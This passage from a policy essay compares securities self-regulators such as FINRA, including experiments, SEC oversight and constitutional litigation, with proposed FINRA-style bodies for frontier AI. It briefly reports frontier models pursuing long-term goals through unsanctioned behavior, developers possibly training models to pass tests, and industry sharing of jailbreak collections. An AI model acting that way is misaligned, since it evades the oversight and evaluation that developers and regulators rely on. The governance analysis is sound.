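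*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) illustrates this with a numerical example. A broker makes an investment that returns 200 with probability 0.25 and 20 otherwise, for an average of 65. Only the broker sees the result. An inspection costs the SRO 10 and the agency 40. As in Reiffen and Robe's model, customers must reward brokers for honesty, and inspections reduce the reward needed. Customers also have alternatives worth between 5 and 105, so more of them hire a broker when they expect to keep more of the return.

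The table works out the averages per investment.

| Who inspects | Low reports inspected | Cost of inspections | Broker's reward | Customer keeps | Customers who invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO, with no agency | 32% | 2 | 21 | 42 | 37% |
| SRO at 32%, agency adds the rest | 67% | 13 | 5 | 47 | 42% |
| SRO alone, to keep the agency out | 67% | 5 | 5 | 55 | 50% |
| Agency alone | 67% | 20 | 5 | 40 | 35% |

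Without a government agency, the SRO inspects 32 percent of low reports, the rate that earns its members the most. The agency prefers 67 percent. Once the agency can conduct inspections too, brokers earn 5 per investment however the two divide the work, so the SRO wants the division that attracts the most customers. It therefore inspects 67 percent itself, and the agency inspects none.

The agency helps customers far more by threatening to step in than by replacing the SRO. If it replaced the SRO altogether, customers would keep slightly less than they did under the lax SRO.

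But the threat weakens as the agency becomes less efficient. If its inspections cost 55, the agency would want to inspect only 54 percent of low reports, and the SRO would need to inspect no more than that. If they cost about 82, roughly eight times the SRO's cost, the agency would want to inspect the same 32 percent that the SRO chooses on its own, and the threat would have no effect.

### The laboratory test

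Van Koten and Ortmann tested the prediction in Prague in December 2011 with 168 participants. Half played the SRO and half the agency. Each kept the same role for ten rounds, with a randomly chosen partner each round. The SRO player chose no inspections, a low inspection rate (32 percent) or a high one (67 percent). The agency player saw this choice and then picked from the same options. The instructions used neutral language, and the payoffs were based on the assumption that customers and brokers would respond as the theory predicts.

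Participants saw a table like this one, in which the SRO's payoff comes first and the agency's second.

| Agency's choice | SRO: none | SRO: low | SRO: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1 | 17, 7 | 11, 13 |
| Low | 14, 4 | 10, 9 | 0, 10 |
| High | 8, 6 | 0, 7 | 0, 9 |

The most the SRO can expect is 11, which it gets by inspecting at the high rate, because the agency then does not inspect. If the SRO chooses the low rate, the agency's best reply is also the low rate, and the SRO gets 10. If the SRO does not inspect at all, the agency chooses the high rate and the SRO gets 8. The SRO would most like to inspect at the low rate while the agency does not inspect, which would give it 17, but the agency would not choose that reply.

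In the last few rounds, 50 to 60 percent of pairs made the predicted choices, compared with the 11 percent expected from random choice. SRO players, who had to anticipate the agency's reply, made most of the mistakes. In the last two rounds, agency players chose their best reply more than 90 percent of the time.

The results were similar when participants had six options or saw the game as a decision tree. In another version, investments succeeded half the time and participants had only three options. With those options, both sides were predicted to choose a low rate, so this version, which 48 people played, did not test whether the SRO would keep the agency out.

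One objection is that the experiment tested only whether people could solve a puzzle when shown the payoffs. Van Koten and Ortmann reply that the payoffs represent how a real SRO and agency would see their situation. Even so, a real SRO has to guess what the agency will do, and many participants chose badly even though they didn't have to guess.

### When the self-regulator cannot commit

The result also requires the agency to know the SRO's actual inspection rate before setting its own. Van Koten (2018) argues in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* that, in practice, an agency may know only what the SRO has announced.

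Suppose the SRO in the payoff table promises to inspect at the high rate, and the agency believes it and does not inspect. The SRO can then switch to the low rate and raise its payoff from 11 to 17. An agency that expects this will inspect for itself. Any inspections by the SRO would then only reduce its members' income, so the SRO stops inspecting. The agency ends up doing all the inspections at the high rate. The SRO gets 8 instead of 11, and the agency gets 6 instead of 13.

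The outcome is the same whether the two sides choose at the same time or the agency commits first. Van Koten tested simultaneous choices with 216 participants, using the same basic design. In the last few rounds, the agency did all the inspections in 75 to 85 percent of pairs, and almost no pairs reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff.

Van Koten proposes that the agency check whether the SRO does what it has announced, and punish it if it does not. The SRO's promise then becomes believable, and the agency can again leave inspections to the SRO. This supervision can be fairly light because the agency does not need to decide how the SRO should do its job.

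An SRO's concern for its reputation might also help, but van Koten leaves this out, and participants in the experiment had little chance to build a reputation because they changed partners every round. The SEC and an exchange deal with each other for decades, so an exchange that breaks a promise can expect closer attention afterward, but only if the SEC finds out. The NYSE put off one promised improvement to its surveillance for six years.

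### What the SEC can do

The SEC supervises both FINRA and the brokers that FINRA regulates, as van Koten's *Self-regulation and governmental oversight* (2021) points out. The SEC can therefore inspect the brokers, which the threat depends on, and check FINRA's work.

FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC reviews and approves them and can amend or abolish rules already in force. In 2021, a company that sells variable annuities asked the SEC to amend or abolish three FINRA arbitration rules, arguing that they conflicted with federal law. The SEC refused. On July 21, 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered the SEC to reconsider because it had not properly explained its refusal, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026). The SEC can leave a FINRA rule alone, but if someone challenges the rule, it may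 have to explain its decision to a court.

The SEC also hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. It threw out $1.6 million in fines against the brokerage Scottsdale Capital Advisors and a lifetime ban on the firm's founder. The firm's lawyers called this "extremely rare", according to The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*, though lawyers have reason to stress how unusual their victory is. If such reversals are rare, FINRA may usually decide cases well, or the SEC may defer to it too readily.

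The SEC can punish an SRO too, but at Nasdaq and the NYSE it did so only after years of poor supervision by the SROs, and it imposed no fine. An SRO's managers could reasonably have expected neglecting their duties to bring little more than embarrassment and an order to improve.

### How closely the SEC examines FINRA

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, must review the SEC's oversight of FINRA every three years. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2021) counted 69 SEC reviews of FINRA in fiscal years 2018 to 2020. Thirteen covered FINRA's own programs and operations, such as its governance. Another 11 each covered one regulatory topic across several of FINRA's examinations of brokers. The remaining 45 each assessed how FINRA had examined a particular firm.

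Most of those 45 reviews began when the SEC's own inspectors found problems that FINRA might have missed at a broker. This resembles the check van Koten recommends, because a second inspector visits the same firm and compares the results. But the SEC completed only about 15 such reviews a year, while FINRA supervised more than 3,400 firms. Because the SEC mostly chose cases where something already looked wrong, the reviews cannot show how often FINRA misses problems.

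The reviews typically found deficiencies, and FINRA proposed ways to correct them. The public cannot judge how serious the deficiencies were, because the SEC treated the details as confidential and GAO left them out of its published report.

GAO's main criticism was that the SEC had no good way to tell whether its oversight was working. The responsible office could meet its objectives, such as holding regular meetings with FINRA and completing its annual inspection plan, even if FINRA's supervision did not improve. The office also lacked some procedures for using the findings of its reviews. GAO had made a similar complaint in 2015, three years after first urging improvements, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC urged to beef up FINRA oversight* (2015).

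These criticisms concern the SEC's management, and GAO did not find that FINRA was failing to catch misconduct. Emily Gordy, a former senior vice president for enforcement at FINRA, made this point in InvestmentNews' *GAO recommends SEC tighten oversight of Finra*, though she also called the SEC's oversight "a little loose".

### Private power and the Constitution

The SEC's control over FINRA also matters legally. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps real control over how the body uses it. Courts have allowed private bodies to help run regulatory programs when public officials have the final say. Frazier writes that the more a private regulator can impose on unwilling firms, the more supervision it needs.

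FINRA's opponents often combine this doctrine with the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Under that clause, the president nominates senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them, although Congress can allow simpler appointments for lower-ranking ones. As the law blog Notice & Comment explains, they argue that FINRA is either a private body with too much freedom from the government or a part of the government whose officials were not properly appointed.

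The most important recent case concerns Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City affiliated with Scottsdale. In March 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. The panel barred the firm permanently and imposed a cease-and-desist order on it. Alpine also had to pay restitution of more than $2.3 million. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued in federal court that October. In April 2023, while the appeal was pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm, saying that Alpine had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times.

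In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine through the faster proceeding before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because the firm would have to close at once, and a later win at the SEC could not undo the damage. The court was considering only a preliminary injunction, so it found that Alpine was likely to win on this point and did not rule on the Appointments Clause. Judge Justin Walker would also have granted the injunction under that clause, according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024).

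FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews an expedited expulsion before it takes effect. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to consider its broader arguments, but the court declined in June 2025. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), FINRA had described itself as a private corporation continuing a "centuries-old tradition" of self-regulation.

On April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell of the federal district court in Washington dismissed the rest of Alpine's case. She held that FINRA is private, so the Appointments Clause does not apply to its officials, and that the SEC controls it closely enough to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She did not decide whether firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury trial. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026)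 reported that this claim has to go directly to an appeals court. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

Other challenges are further from being resolved. In March 2026, a court in North Carolina dismissed a suit by the broker Frank Black for lack of jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026). His lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation announced in *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026) that the judge had agreed that FINRA was unconstitutional, but without jurisdiction the court could not settle that question. In April, Boustead Securities and others sued in Delaware, arguing that FINRA's public accusations can shut a firm out of the market before the SEC acts, according to Shumaker's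 *FINRA Under Fire* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit may rule on an Appointments Clause question in William Kielczewski's challenge to FINRA penalties that the SEC upheld. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, filed a brief supporting him on July 22, before the court had scheduled oral argument. It argues that the penalties are void because no constitutional officeholder appointed FINRA's hearing officers.

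### Whether an AI version would survive

Two weeks later, Zac Morgan, one of the lawyers on that brief, applied the same argument to AI. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that an industry body with FINRA's powers would enforce federal law through officials whom the president had not appointed. He concludes that there "can't be a FINRA for AI" because FINRA is itself unconstitutional.

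Judge Howell rejected this view of FINRA in April, though a higher court could still adopt it. Even then, Congress might be able to save an AI regulator by having the government appoint its senior officials. Frazier recommends politically accountable appointments for key officials when a body has coercive powers. Such appointments would also keep AI developers from choosing the people who supervise them, but would make the regulator less of an industry body.

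Frazier thinks an AI self-regulator could satisfy the Constitution, but doubts that it would still be worth having. The main attraction of self-regulation is speed, and every approval or appeal that gives the government more control also takes time. In Alpine, for example, FINRA began its expedited proceeding in April 2023, and the parties were still disputing FINRA's powers three years later.

An AI regulator that had to wait for an agency's review before blocking a dangerous model might act only after the model had reached the public, but one that could act immediately might mistakenly delay a developer by months. The Alpine ruling does not settle which approach the Constitution allows, because it concerned the closure of a whole firm, and a court might view a short delay to one model more like an ordinary penalty. Frazier suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review and temporary safeguards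 during appeals, which would reduce the harm from either kind of mistake.

He also proposes dividing the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency with expertise in its field. One body might test for cybersecurity risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. The private bodies would set technical standards and test models, but an agency would either make any decision to punish a developer or block a model, or review it before it took effect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would set minimum requirements for all the private bodies.

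This would leave the most coercive decisions to the government, and the private bodies could update their tests without waiting for a government ruling. But Frazier acknowledges that developers might choose the most lenient body. A general-purpose model can also pose both cybersecurity and biological risks, so its developer might have to satisfy several bodies, which would take up some of the time Frazier hopes to save.

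Making membership voluntary at first would also avoid the constitutional problem. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* points out that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. An AI body could likewise develop its tests before Congress decided whether to make membership compulsory, which the article calls the "constitutional hinge". The article's principle is to "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". But the least careful developers could refuse to join, just as most securities dealers stayed out of their voluntary association in the 1930s.

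All these proposals need an agency that can judge the private body's work. But the case for a private body starts from the government's lack of AI expertise, as Frazier writes in the abstract of a separate paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). If the agency cannot evaluate a model, it cannot credibly threaten to inspect developers itself. A court may also doubt that the agency controls the private body if the agency does not understand that body's decisions.

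However, the agency would not need to know as much as the developers. In Van Koten and Ortmann's example, the threat works even though the agency's inspections cost four times as much as the SRO's. Frazier's abstract also cites tests in which Britain's AI institute, a government body, documented how frontier models may pursue long-term goals through unsanctioned behavior. A government can therefore acquire at least some ability to inspect these models directly.

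## The AI industry bodies that exist and those proposed

No private body can yet fine an AI developer or stop it from releasing a model. The largest developers belong to an industry association and can follow voluntary international standards, and some let outside evaluators into their offices. In 2026, Google, the head of Google DeepMind, officials in the Trump administration and the legal writer Mark Thomas each proposed a stronger body modelled on FINRA.

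| Existing body | Who belongs | Who pays | Who governs | What it can demand | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI companies | Its members | Members' representatives | Published safety guidelines, participation and funding | No published penalty |
| International standards committee on AI | National standards bodies | National bodies and the experts' employers | National bodies, by vote | Nothing directly | It goes without a certificate |
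| Embedded evaluators | Outside groups that a company admits | Differs by group | Each group, within terms agreed with the company | The access the company has agreed to | The group can report it, but cannot compel access |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It is a non-profit that identifies good safety practice, supports research and helps its members share information, mainly about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It says it does not lobby (Frontier Model Forum, *Our mission*). As of April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

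The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and show that it can build or deploy such models at scale. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside research and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The Forum requires a safety policy but lets each company decide how strict to make it, and lists no penalty for breaking it.

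Anthropic, for example, gave up its guarantee on the safety of new models in early 2026, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." It remains a member of the Forum, which Thomas calls a "proto-SRO" that lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

The Frontier Model Forum's board consists of one representative from each member. Four of the six people named in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) had "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles, and none was independent of the members. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. FINRA's budget, by comparison, is about $1.3 billion.

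The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund paid for by its founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in its second round of grants, in November 2025. An earlier grant helped the non-profit SecureBio develop a 322-question test of how well a model can help with practical laboratory work on viruses.

In March 2025 all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum planned to try the same arrangement with non-member developers. Sharing is voluntary and confidential, so members may withhold findings, and outsiders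 cannot tell how often they do. In a May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguished this kind of exchange from incident reporting, in which a company notifies the government, usually because the law requires it.

The Forum's newest project is a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. An assessor scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites comments until December 21, 2026, and includes endorsements from every member except Meta. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors score the same jailbreak similarly. A shared scale would make companies' findings easier to compare, but it does not oblige a company to withdraw a model whose safeguards fail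 badly.

### An international standards committee

Formal standards bodies have a wider membership than the Forum. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which vote on drafts written by experts, many of whom work for technology companies. The American National Standards Institute runs the committee's secretariat.

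The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in 2023. It describes how an organization should manage AI, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing its own performance. A company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets the standard. The standard does not limit a model's capabilities, and compliance is voluntary unless a customer or a law requires certification.

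Governments can give such standards more force. Thomas points out that the European Union's AI Act relies on private bodies made up mostly of industry participants to write its technical standards. Google likewise wants a new US regulator to draw on standards from ISO, the American institute and the Frontier Model Forum.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have used outside testers for several years. Since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Such groups usually had access to one model at a time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to take in evaluators permanently and give them access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments,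 report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

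In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not enough to double its pace. Anthropic was less certain in a fuller version that METR read in confidence. METR calculated from the figures there that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public received this verdict without most of the evidence. An evaluator with such access can correct a company in public, but readers still have to trust the evaluator's reading of documents they cannot see.

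Before the October announcement, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a research center with some of them. The comparison with banks is weakest on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor.

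In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay matters most when a group finds a problem shortly before a release, because the public could then learn of it only after the model was in use.

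### The proposals of spring and summer 2026

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published his first plan on April 29. He argued that a developer that spends longer on testing releases its models later and loses customers to competitors. He therefore proposed that Congress require every large developer to join one self-regulator and obey the same rules. The Frontier Model Forum would take on this role under a new government agency. Its board would include a representative of each member and independent directors, and members' fees would fund the Forum.

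In Thomas's example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results before release. If it releases the model without doing so, the self-regulator can suspend the model and fine the developer, and the agency can sue if the self-regulator does nothing.

The government took a milder approach at first. According to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), an executive order in June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that the government gained no power to approve or block a model.

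Later that month, officials intervened more forcefully. Export controls led Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models temporarily, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies considered the intervention excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. Developers who supported a permanent regulator that summer were therefore comparing it with unpredictable intervention as well as with no intervention.

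On June 25, 2026, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. The FARO would be funded by industry, have both independent and industry directors, and sit under a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed that framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also have to attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once the FARO had adopted technical standards.

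Under Google's plan, auditors would review a predefined set of documents, companies could correct problems before a report became final, and the FARO would keep the reports confidential. These terms would protect companies' trade secrets and might encourage them to fix problems quickly. But auditors would be less likely to find something a company left out of the documents, and the public would not learn which companies had needed correction.

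OpenAI preferred to build on existing government bodies and laws. Its *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* points to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, and to state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even so, the companies' positions were fairly close. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all wanted outside testing before release and a US body that could limit access to dangerous models.

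*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis published on July 14, proposes a body that would identify frontier models by their scores on regularly updated benchmarks instead of by the computing power used to train them. Developers would at first submit these models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

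Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the administration's plan for a regulator under the SEC. The plan would let financial firms, which were worried about cyberattacks, set safety standards with AI companies. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

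Thomas published a more detailed design on July 30. The table compares it with the earlier plans.

| Plan | Who belongs | Who pays | Who governs | What it can demand | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Developers above a size threshold | Developers | One director per member, plus independent directors | Tests before release | Suspension of the model, fines or a ban |
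| Google, June | Developers of frontier models | Industry | Independent and industry directors | A published framework, yearly audits and a statement before release | Not described |
| Hassabis, July | Developers whose models pass set benchmarks | Mostly industry | A board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Access to models up to 30 days before release | Nothing at first; later, no US release |
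| Bessent, July | Developers of advanced models | Undecided | Undecided, under the SEC | Undecided | Undecided |
| Thomas, July | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Computing providers | A majority of independent directors | Tests and audits, including of models used only internally | Extra tests or monitoring; suspension or large fines from the supervisor |

### Thomas's July design

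In the July version, a company would have to join if it maintained a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Thomas accepts that this measures the scale of training, not how dangerous a model is, and wants to replace it with a capability test. The supervisor would control the threshold because existing members might otherwise set it to suit themselves. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

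Thomas also changed the board. Members would elect the industry directors together, so no company would have a guaranteed seat once membership grew large enough. Independent directors would outnumber industry directors by two or three. Terms would last more than four years, and only the board could remove a director. Thomas considers this the main protection against political pressure, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will.

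A candidate for an independent seat would need a majority of both the industry directors and the sitting independent directors. On a board with 10 industry seats and 12 independent seats, one of them vacant, the candidate would need six of the 10 industry votes and six of the 11 independent votes. Neither group could appoint an ally over the other's objection, but five industry directors could block anyone they expected to be strict. The supervisor could veto a candidate even if both groups approved.

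The supervisor would be a new agency, still within the Commerce Department, built from the parts of CAISI that test models before release and coordinate with other agencies. Thomas prefers this to the SEC, which has long experience with self-regulators but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge cyber and biological threats. Building on CAISI also has risks, since its director resigned in July after about three months and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

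Thomas expects a self-regulator to write only the minimum set of rules. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date and write its own if the response was inadequate. This would turn the threat in DeMarzo and colleagues' model into a legal power. To keep the supervisor from taking over, the law would limit the subjects it could address and require public comment, stated reasons and court review.

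Enforcement staff, separate from the test designers, would audit developers from the selection of training data to the monitoring of released models. Most disputes would end in an agreement to fix the problem. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The self-regulator would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave suspensions and large fines mainly to the supervisor. Each developer would also appoint a safety officer, who might need a license from the self-regulator to approve test results. The self-regulator could then revoke the license of an officer who approved poor tests. Other companies would recognize the license, which would help an officer who resisted an employer.

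A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the self-regulator, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas estimates that a skilled AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A hypothetical body with 200 engineers and $100 million in other costs would need $300 million a year, which a 0.1 percent levy on $300 billion of computing sales would raise. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate, so that neither the industry nor the self-regulator could push the budget to an extreme.

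Thomas argues that the levy would reduce any one developer's influence over the budget, since every user of US computing would contribute. The effect may be smaller than he suggests, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But they could not cut the body's income by resigning, as they could if it depended on voluntary fees.

Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory. Until then, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the agreed standards.

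### Ball's competing private bodies

In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball proposed having several private governing bodies instead of one. The government would certify the bodies, and each developer could choose which to join, or join none. Members would be protected from some lawsuits. If one member had a serious safety failure, the government could withdraw the body's certification, and every member would lose that protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid lax bodies and monitor its fellow members.

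Thomas's plan has a single self-regulator that developers cannot leave, so the supervisor has to keep it from becoming lax or oppressive. Ball's plan lets developers leave a slow or badly run body, and relies on their fear of losing legal protection to keep them from choosing a lenient one.

In his April article, Thomas objects that Ball's plan also allows small bodies for specialized uses of AI. He argues that a body with only a few members has too little peer pressure to stop one of them from breaking the rules. A minimum number of members would help, but Thomas thinks the result would resemble a self-regulator without proper government oversight or public rule-making. However, peer pressure does not always grow with membership. Two members can watch each other more easily than 20 can, and each has more to lose from the other's mistake if the government is willing to withdraw certification.

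Thomas makes a similar criticism of SB 813, a California bill under which a state commission would license private organizations to verify AI companies. Companies that passed would gain some protection from liability, but participation would be voluntary, so a developer in a hurry could decline the protection and skip the checks. Thomas also objects that the bill gives developers no direct part in writing the standards, which he thinks would leave the commission short of information. Critics who fear industry control would see developers' lack of a direct role as an advantage.

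### Objections to a FINRA for AI

Apart from the constitutional dispute, most critics of the FINRA-style plans doubt that such a body would be independent. Kahn cites complaints that FINRA itself favors the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules. SLCG, a consulting firm that advises law firms handling securities disputes, found that FINRA labeled no brokerage "restricted" in the first year it could, although SLCG judged that at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG worked from public records, so FINRA may have had information that SLCG lacked.

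Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They accept the FINRA model as a reasonable starting point but would divide the work. Only funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested", AI companies could fund shared testing equipment, and a third group would carry out the evaluations. Thomas's levy would not meet this standard, because part of the money for writing rules would come from AI developers.

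Nguyen and colleagues also raise problems that FINRA never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would be a major target for spies, and its findings might have to be secret. Foreign governments may not trust an American body funded by American companies. The science of testing is also not yet settled. Models can become too capable for a benchmark to measure, and a certificate may no longer be accurate after a developer changes the model.

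Hassabis's plan drew criticism for starting with voluntary tests. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical reasons for this but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Hassabis wrote only that the tests could become compulsory "quickly" once they had proved effective, and did not say who would decide whether they had. Kahn added that a rule about US sales would not cover a model that another country built for its own military.

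Google's plan also raises a concern about which harms the regulator would address. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that the company is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The FARO would cover national security and public safety, leaving other laws to cover matters such as jobs, copyright and children's use of chatbots. A narrow task is easier to do well, but the industry-funded experts would have no duty to examine the harms that most people encounter.

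Joseph Hoefer supports a FINRA for AI, but in *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026) he warns that a body with only a handful of members could become a cartel. He proposes that any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Thomas sees the small number of members as an advantage, because a supervisor can watch a dozen developers far more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers.

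### US action since August

The draft executive order for an AI self-regulator had stalled by the end of August, and by early December neither Congress nor the administration had created one. The White House turned to a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited this promise when it announced METR's access.

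The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The following month, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A compulsory body that could block models would be hard to reconcile with that position, though a voluntary one might not be.

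Developers have begun to discuss limits among themselves. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that the two men suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

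Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 with the company's figures and an offer to collaborate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it could push developers toward reinforcement learning, trial-and-error training that can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. Competitors that agreed to hold back their products might also face antitrust claims, which is one reason Thomas wants Congress to exempt cooperation on safety.

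## What the exchange record predicts for AI bodies

An AI safety body would have a harder job than an exchange, because the people who most need its protection are not its customers. It would also encounter serious harm far less often, supervise far fewer firms and have no membership seats to turn into shares. The history of exchanges is therefore a better guide to some parts of its work than to others.

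### Harm to people who are not customers

In Reiffen and Robe's model, an exchange polices its brokers because customers who expect to lose money will trade elsewhere. A for-profit exchange has a second reason, since customers will pay a higher fee for honest prices. AI customers can likewise leave a developer whose product deletes their files or leaks their data. But if someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer, so they have no business to take elsewhere and nobody can charge them for their safety.

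Reiffen and Robe did not study this case, but we can extend the earlier worked example to cover it. In that example, a broker who always lies takes an average of $4 per trade, customers can get $97 elsewhere, and the for-profit exchange spends 40 cents per trade on inspections that make lying pointless. Now suppose customers bear only part of the $4 loss and strangers bear the rest.

| Share of the loss that customers bear | Mutual exchange's inspection rate | Shareholders' profit per trade without inspections | Shareholders' profit per trade with inspections | For-profit exchange's inspection rate |
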